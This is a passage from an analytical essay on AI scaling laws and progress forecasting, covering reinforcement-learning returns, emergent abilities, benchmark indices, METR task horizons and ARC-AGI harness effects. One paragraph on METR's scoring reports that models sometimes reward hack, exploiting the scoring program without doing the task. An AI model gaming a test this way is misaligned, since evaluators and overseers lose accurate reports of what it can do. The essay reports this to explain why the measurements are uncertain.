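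The exponent is not always fixed, either. In experiments at Bell Laboratories, it varied with the difficulty of the task. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, the exponent for data shifted steadily as the training material became more or less predictable, while the exponent for model size stayed near 0.5. The models were very small, so the result shows only that the choice of data can change the exponent. Ord himself thinks someone might discover a learning method with much better returns, since people achieve general intelligence without reading the whole internet.

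Developers who run short of good text can't make up for the shortage with larger models alone. On the corrected fit, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.89, because making a model larger doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

Scaling may be worth paying for even if its returns are poor. Ord suggests that early enthusiasts saw that a large company could afford training runs thousands of times bigger than any before, and that a system able to do much of human work would repay the cost. A fall in loss might also be worth more to customers than an equal fall before it. These arguments about value weaken the objection to cost, but they don't change the exponent.

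### Returns to reinforcement learning

The scaling laws describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the controlled test on this stage. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the chip that does most AI training.

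Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They set aside 1,000 problems, let the model try each one 16 times, and recorded how often it succeeded. A power law gave unstable fits to this pass rate, so they used an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint/compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the compute at which training has delivered half of its total gain. With a steepness of 2, about what they found for their best recipe, three times the midpoint compute delivers 90% of the gain and ten times delivers 99%. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless developers raise the ceiling.

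The researchers used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run to predict its performance up to 100,000, and the measured points followed the predicted curve closely. A much larger model was just as predictable, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

But different training recipes had different ceilings, and a recipe that looked better at first could end up worse. In one comparison, using more precise numbers for the calculations in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, with a margin of error of about two points between repeated runs. Someone who had seen only the less precise version might have mistaken its plateau for the limit of reinforcement learning, as critics of speech recognition had mistaken a plateau for a limit in 2010.

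The smooth curves also covered only problems of the same kind as those in training. When the researchers used small batches of problems, progress on outside benchmarks stalled early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. In their better runs, outside results improved along with the main curve, but the researchers left to later work a full study of how well the training carries over to other kinds of problems.

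*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. The simpler law must eventually fail, because no pass rate can exceed 100%, but most training runs end long before the plateau that would show which law is right. Predictions for up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and more variable in coding and planning. On present evidence, reinforcement learning is therefore less regular than pre-training. Kaplan and colleagues followed some pre-training trends across a ten-millionfold range, whereas the successful forecasts here mostly extend to twice the compute or a little more.

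### Compute spent while answering

A model can also use more compute after training, by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in 2024, it published charts of accuracy on a demanding mathematics competition for high-school students. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses them to compare the gains from compute for answering with the gains from compute for reinforcement learning. With 100 times the compute for answering, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

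These figures count against the most pessimistic reading of Coveney and Succi. Going from 20% to 80% correct cuts mistakes fourfold for 100 times the compute, which is far better than a tenfold cut for ten billion times the compute. But the figures come from competition problems with definite answers, and 80% is well short of the reliability Coveney and Succi have in mind. Ord finds a similar slope for compute used while answering on several benchmarks, but also finds cases where accuracy levels off below 80%.

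Ord thinks the early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started from almost none. If this stage uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, expanding it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two stages are equal, another tenfold expansion multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two stages were equal for its Grok 4 by July 2025. Using more compute to answer questions has a different drawback, since developers must use it again for every question. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* argues that this recurring use of compute accounts for most of the recent progress.

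Ord also estimates that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT models would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less reliable than the slopes, because it depends on several rough conversions between kinds of compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that its efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3. It adds that the price of reaching any level of ability falls quickly, so answers that are expensive now may not remain so. Khatri and colleagues' results support the point about efficiency, since the returns they measured varied with both the training recipe and the size of the model.

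In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord said he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards, but allowed that new ways of using compute might replace those that run out. He was neutral on whether the pre-training scaling laws would continue to hold. Progress could slow even if they did, because developers might no longer be able to afford the next increase in scale.

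## Whether lower prediction error brings the promised ability

Developers pay for large training runs because they want a model that can write programs or solve problems, and they expect these abilities to improve as the loss falls. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) splits this expectation into two hypotheses.

The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on new text falls as a power law when developers add compute. An experiment could refute it by showing that the loss stops falling. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only if it is connected to ability. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. That would matter a great deal, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model still can't do something,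 a supporter can reply that an even larger one will, so no result counts against the hypothesis.

Supporters argue that to predict new text, a model has to find compact regularities in the text it has seen, and that the most compact way to predict text about the world may be to simulate the world. Ilya Sutskever made a similar argument when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that models learn such simulations at least some of the time. One of their examples is a language model that formed an internal representation of the board while learning to play Othello, and used it to choose moves. But we can't tell from this argument which simulation a model will learn next, or how much compute it will take.

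They recommend that researchers put exact predictions on record before the experiment, as many social scientists now do. A prediction that a particular model will reach a particular score on a named task can turn out to be wrong. A run of successful predictions would replace a vague claim with narrower ones that people can check, though it wouldn't prove the strong hypothesis in general.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

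Much of the strong hypothesis's appeal comes from a set of striking graphs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In three-digit addition, the GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

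The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that this was because it reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM also reads only from left to right, but it was trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and scored above chance, so the developers' guess was reasonable but wrong. Even PaLM did no better than chance on dozens of other tasks, though, and no one could tell from the graphs which of those a model trained with more compute would solve.

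### Ten steps, all or nothing

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance of getting each step right, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the others, its chance of a correct answer is the step accuracy multiplied by itself ten times:

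| Step accuracy | Average steps right, out of 10 | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising step accuracy from 80% to 90% adds one correct step on average but more than triples the number of correct answers. At a step accuracy of 50%, only about one answer in a thousand is correct, so the model will usually score zero on a 100-question test. A graph of the last column would make the ability seem to appear suddenly, even though the model had been improving steadily.

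Real mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote, but the GPT-3 models behaved much as this calculation predicts. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the larger models' scores jumped when only a perfect answer counted. When the researchers instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, scores improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored better than chance under the strict rule. The researchers also found that over 92% of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, used one of two all-or-nothing metrics. They could create a sudden "ability" in image-processing networks, too, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

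Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers was already falling while the scores stayed flat. They thought this did not explain why the scores rose when they did or show how to predict the scale at which they would rise.

For many purposes, people care about the strict score, since a program with one wrong line may not run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that the smooth metric may be a product of hindsight, because researchers looked for it only after they had seen the jump. A smoothly improving measure of arithmetic would have been little help in 2020 if nobody knew to watch it.

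### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Some jumps remain even when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, using accuracy and two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right answer. On all three measures, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved.

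The way multiple-choice tests are scored may account for part of this. A model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, so its score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong option 3%, with most of the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 12% and 15%. The larger model gives the right option three times the probability that the small one did, but it answers incorrectly.

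*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, follow compute. On about 90% of the questions, the probability of the right option correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75). That share fell to about 40% when the probability was measured relative to those of the other options, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. A continuous metric that included the wrong options did hardly any better than accuracy. Using a continuous metric therefore doesn't make a test score predictable if forecasting it also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

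Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models differed only in the random numbers used to start training, their results on addition fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous metric. An ability could therefore appear in one run and be missing from another of the same size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms the effect in a published family of language models and finds that when an ability appears during training is also random. It discusses the hypothesis that a model learns a great many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the loss curve looks smooth because it sums so many small jumps. If that is right, a smooth loss curve contains almost no information about when a model will learn any one skill.

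Both sides of the dispute seem to be partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is poor evidence that the model's ability jumped. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), accepts that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all.

### Predictions from smaller runs

OpenAI had already done what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call for, a year before they called for it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Before training ended, OpenAI also registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The published prediction for one group was very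 accurate. OpenAI says the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

These predictions about a useful skill were exact and could have failed, but they did not concern a new ability. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and its method worked only for problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in many attempts. The method could therefore predict how much better GPT-4 would be at something small models could already do occasionally. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the report omits GPT-4's size and training compute.

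The report describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task is to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds at the time and regardless of how it turned out. A forecaster who extended the trend in earlier scores would have wrongly predicted further decline, even though the loss was falling as expected throughout.

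Such irregular trends are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend. The 39% includes only tasks that closely followed a simple line after a standard transformation. A task that follows an S-shaped curve would not qualify, so the other 61% is not the share of forecasts that missed.

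The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another with a different setup. Some of the irregularity may come from how researchers run their experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that even the scaling law for loss did not show up in small models when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. It became accurate when they tried 256.

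Other studies have done better than the 39% figure might suggest. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted scores directly to compute, without using the loss. Its forecasts for 12 benchmarks were off by about 2 percentage points on average, for training runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run fitted. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error was 5.6 points. The fit included only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so, as with OpenAI, the forecasts started from models that already had some of the ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) lists Owen (2024) as another attempt to fit scores directly to compute.

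In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a run with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit also matched its predicted benchmark score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to extrapolate from the training records of published models. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 points, compared with 3.6 for fitted S-curves, and it did not have to assume that every task follows a curve of the same shape.

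### When the small models score zero

Forecasting is hardest when small models show no sign of the ability, which is the case at issue in the strong hypothesis. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets a signal from such models by giving them help. On GSM8K, models in the Delphi series scored almost nothing until their training compute reached 10^22 operations. When shown a worked solution with half its words hidden, models with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. The paper could therefore fit one formula to both and use it to estimate a larger model's score without help.

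In their most successful trial, the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word of the answer. They used Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. That model scored 25.9%, within 3 points of the forecast, while a standard fit to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the typical forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

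This is the best answer so far to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, because it gives an exact forecast of an ability that the small models didn't visibly have. But the large models already existed, so the forecast was tested on known results, not made in advance. The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored zero without help. Those cases could show whether the method produces false passes, meaning forecasts of success that don't come true. Someone also has to choose the task and supply worked solutions, which is easy for school mathematics but impossible for a problem that nobody has solved.

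Even a correct forecast of a model's score may not predict its ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that human intelligence tests are informative because people who do well on one tend to do well on others. Journalists have reported IQs for language models, but without the same pattern of correlations, it is unclear what those IQs measure.

### From the loss curve to the goal

Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. A 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design, although it is hard to know in advance what those abilities will be. The link is much weaker across models trained differently. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this with the models' rankings on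 six difficult tests. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A measure based on how well the models predicted worked solutions to the test problems reached 0.81. Developers keep changing their data and training methods, so a loss curve from one generation of models may be a poor guide to the abilities of the next.

Forecasting a score through the loss requires estimating both the future loss and the score that loss will bring, and the errors add up. Krajewski and colleagues found that their direct fits beat this two-stage method for that reason. Even a small error can grow quickly over many steps. In the ten-step example, if the forecast step accuracy is 95% but could be wrong by 2 points either way, the share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. For a task of a hundred steps, the range is from less than 0.1% to about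 5%.

A good fit also cannot show that the goal is within reach. Krajewski and colleagues' formula approaches 100% as compute grows because they assumed that a perfect score was possible. They also give a version with a lower ceiling, to allow for faulty questions. The assumption does little harm within the range of their experiments, but anyone who used the formula to argue that models will eventually master a task would be assuming the conclusion.

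The loss curve is also the same whether a developer wants a model that writes short programs or one that does the work of a scientist, so a smooth fall in loss can't distinguish a reachable goal from an unreachable one. It is good evidence that the next model will predict text better, and fair evidence that it will improve on tasks whose scores have already followed the loss. It provides very little evidence about whether models will reach a goal far beyond the tasks researchers have measured.

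## Benchmark and task-length records of language models since 2020

Since loss curves are weak evidence about distant goals, most claims of progress are based on what released models can do. Two records cover several years and many companies. One is an index that combines benchmark scores, and the other estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. Like the chess ratings, both records mix the effects of compute, data and better methods.

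### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark seldom lasts long enough to show a trend. Weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%, so it separates only the models in between. Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by linking 41 benchmarks. Suppose models A and B both take an easy test, and B and C both take a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare A with C.

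The method comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. It assumes that a model's score depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, without using release dates or compute, so any regular rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

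Epoch AI gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks. A model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a programming benchmark with a shallow slope, but about 13 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a steep slope.

Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the acceleration came in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. At 14 points a year, models can go from failing most of the ARC-AGI puzzles to solving most of them in under a year, so a sudden rise on one steep benchmark is compatible with steady progress overall.

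The published scores allow a direct smooth-returns test. A straight line through the six record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 also rises by 14 points a year. Extended forward, it gives these values for some of the later record-holders:

| Model | Released | Value on the line | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
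| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI's data contain seven later records, and the line's largest error is for GPT-5 Pro. The line clearly passes the test, although nobody could have drawn exactly this line in August 2025, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in.

The older trend, for models without reasoning, was also fairly smooth, but extending it to June 2026 gives about 144. That is nearly 19 points too low, because the trend described one way of building models and developers then found a better one. The current trend could prove too low or too high for a similar reason.

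Some of the recent rapid progress may be specific to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Those three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be unlike the conditions developers train for, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

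Epoch AI's index has no score that marks the ability to do a scientist's job, or any other job, whereas chess forecasters could mark the world champion's rating on their graphs. The index's units are also partly a matter of convention. The essay *General capability* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing comes from modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. A model can also score high on the index and fail at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that led the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

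### Gains per year and gains per unit of effort

Developers' inputs have been growing exponentially, so a steady gain each year means a shrinking gain for each unit of effort. If compute were the only cause of progress, the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that Ord cites would mean that each 14-point gain took four times the compute of the previous one. A developer who started with one unit of compute would have to add 3 units for the first year's gain, 12 for the second and 48 for the third.

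By Ord's figures, effective compute, which includes better algorithms, grows about twelvefold a year, so a gain of 14 points a year is about 4 points per doubling. At that rate, progress would slow to about 6 points a year if training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace. This calculation is rough because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, but it shows how steady progress could slow even if the relationship between effective compute and scores stayed the same.

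Outsiders can't test this properly on the newest models. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that training compute figures were much scarcer for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and especially for recent ones. In late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so OpenAI in effect published a loss curve by date. A test for smooth returns would also need the training compute for each model.

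### How long a task

The non-profit METR measures AI progress by a model's 50% task horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it calculates this figure from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first pays experts to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task, with software that lets it use tools, and fits a curve for the chance of success as the tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

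chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and s is the steepness. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If the horizon is two hours and the steepness is 1, the model has a 33% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. It reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour, though METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

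The horizon is an average over tasks of very unequal difficulty. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster. The people timed were new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

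Published doubling times differ widely:

| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first set of tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| All models to April 2026 | about 188 days | 3.8 times |
| Models since 2023 | about 129 days | 7 times |
| Models since 2024 | about 3.5 months | 11 times |

The first figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Poleg's *Old/New* takes the next two from METR's results file, and the last comes from a forum analysis, *METR Time Horizons*. The figures differ mostly because they start from different dates, and growth was faster in the later years.

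The measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR adopted a larger set in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% (METR, 2026). The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, or one or two extra doublings, although no model had changed. The new doubling time was still within the old margin of error. An exponential trend is well supported, but its exact pace is much less certain than a figure like 129 days suggests.

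Scores are also uncertain because models sometimes cheat by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review them before it settles the scores. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, and it succeeds without cheating in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the reviewers drop those runs, and 70% if they accept them. The same ten runs can put the horizon below or above eight hours, depending on the rule. None of the three rules is obviously right, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating.

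In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model mostly succeeds and longer ones on which it mostly fails. It had too few of the longer tasks for the strongest models, so one or two results could shift the estimate by many hours. A separate group had the same problem with short tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, because the model had nearly reached the top of the scale. The record therefore no longer showed whether the trend was continuing among the strongest models.

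METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's suspicion that the fast trend applies mainly to work a computer can check.

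### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has a more basic objection to such records. He argues that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by training it on enough examples or building in enough knowledge of the task. A high score then reflects what the developer put in and doesn't show how well the system would handle an unfamiliar task. If two people play chess equally well, but one has practised for ten years and the other for one, the second learned faster. Chollet therefore wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

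If he is right, a method could pass the smooth-returns test on a hundred benchmarks because its developers had trained models for each one in turn. The faster gains in mathematics and programming are consistent with this. The objection is weaker if the goal is a particular skill, since customers who want a working program don't mind how much practice the model needed. Practice on many tasks may also make new ones easier to learn.

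The ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. In the first two generations, the solver sees a few worked examples and must answer a new case. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive. The player enters a small, unfamiliar game without instructions and must explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that people can solve every game and that the score takes into account the number of actions used. A player who learns from few actions learns efficiently in roughly Chollet's sense.

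Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long conversations. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5, released the same month, scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

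| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores because they worked under the same conditions. It supports the claim that Astra is much better than its predecessors at these games. Astra scored 99.9% with software designed to suit it. Many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this as a comparison of two different tests and admits that TNW's own coverage had done the same.

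The effect of the harness, the replaceable software around a model, also makes the earlier low scores doubtful. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. Strands Agents, a harness vendor, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 as its own result. If that holds up, most of the apparent gap between Opus 5 and a perfect score came from the harness.

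Astra's results partly answer Chollet. On the Provider Adapter harness it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. But the count includes only actions taken during the game, not the enormous amount of material Astra learned from beforehand. People also bring years of experience to the games, so it isn't clear what a fair count would include. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite aims, unlike most problems outside them.

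Other evidence on learning from experience is less favourable. In July 2026, before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it, and the results suggested that they struggle to. Mastering a small game quickly and improving at a large one over many attempts may be different abilities.

### Faulty questions and full marks

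Errors in the answer key and leaked questions can also make a benchmark record misleading. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a perfect solver will level off at about 90%, and the curve will look as though the method has reached its limit. If questions or answers leak into the training data, a model can score well from memory, which would overstate its ability. ARC Prize guards against leaks by testing on unpublished games.

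FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how common faults in a benchmark can be. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, reports that the second version corrected 135 problems and removed 12. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed much the same. This suggests that correct answers to the faulty problems had been marked wrong, and that the original scores were more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how well any one model did.

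Within months, models had solved nearly all of the corrected version. On Tier 4, the hardest part, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's figures, as reproduced by Vellum. A benchmark is saturated at that level. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is, so the curve has to flatten. In the index's formula, too, a test that is far too easy for a model gives almost no information about its capability. Saturation is evidence of success at the problems on the test, but forecasters can no longer use the test to track further progress.

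### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved problems avoid some of these faults, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew, and mathematicians won't soon run out of questions. Epoch AI keeps a list of such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of them, and Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed it, confirmed the solution, according to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*. Three other models then solved the same problem using a general-purpose harness, so the ability was not limited to one company's model.

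Much larger claims followed. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. In November 2026, *AI #196*, by the commentator thezvi, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the result stands, it is stronger evidence than any benchmark score against a low limit on AI's mathematical ability.

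Such results are still hard to use in the smooth-returns test. People announce the problems that models solve but rarely count the ones that models attempted without success, so the announcements give no success rate. A list drawn up beforehand, like Epoch AI's, makes it possible to calculate one, but its problems differ so much in difficulty that the number solved may not change for months and then jump.

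## Studies that classify the errors that remain

Two systems that each get 5% of answers wrong can have very different prospects if one makes scattered mistakes and the other fails on every question of a certain type. The error-kind test looks for this difference, and it goes back to Bar-Hillel's claim that good translation needs knowledge of the world. If he was right, a better dictionary and grammar could remove many of a translation program's mistakes but never the rest. To apply the test, researchers sort a system's mistakes into categories, then count each category again after developers have given the method more data, compute or effort. Errors are of the same kind if their category shrinks in step with the others, and of a new kind if it shrinks little and comes to make up most of the errors that remain.

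Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers increase the resources tenfold, twice:

| | At first | 10 times the resources | 100 times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Category A | 15% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Category B | 5% | 4% | 3.5% |
| B's share of the errors | 25% | 40% | 70% |

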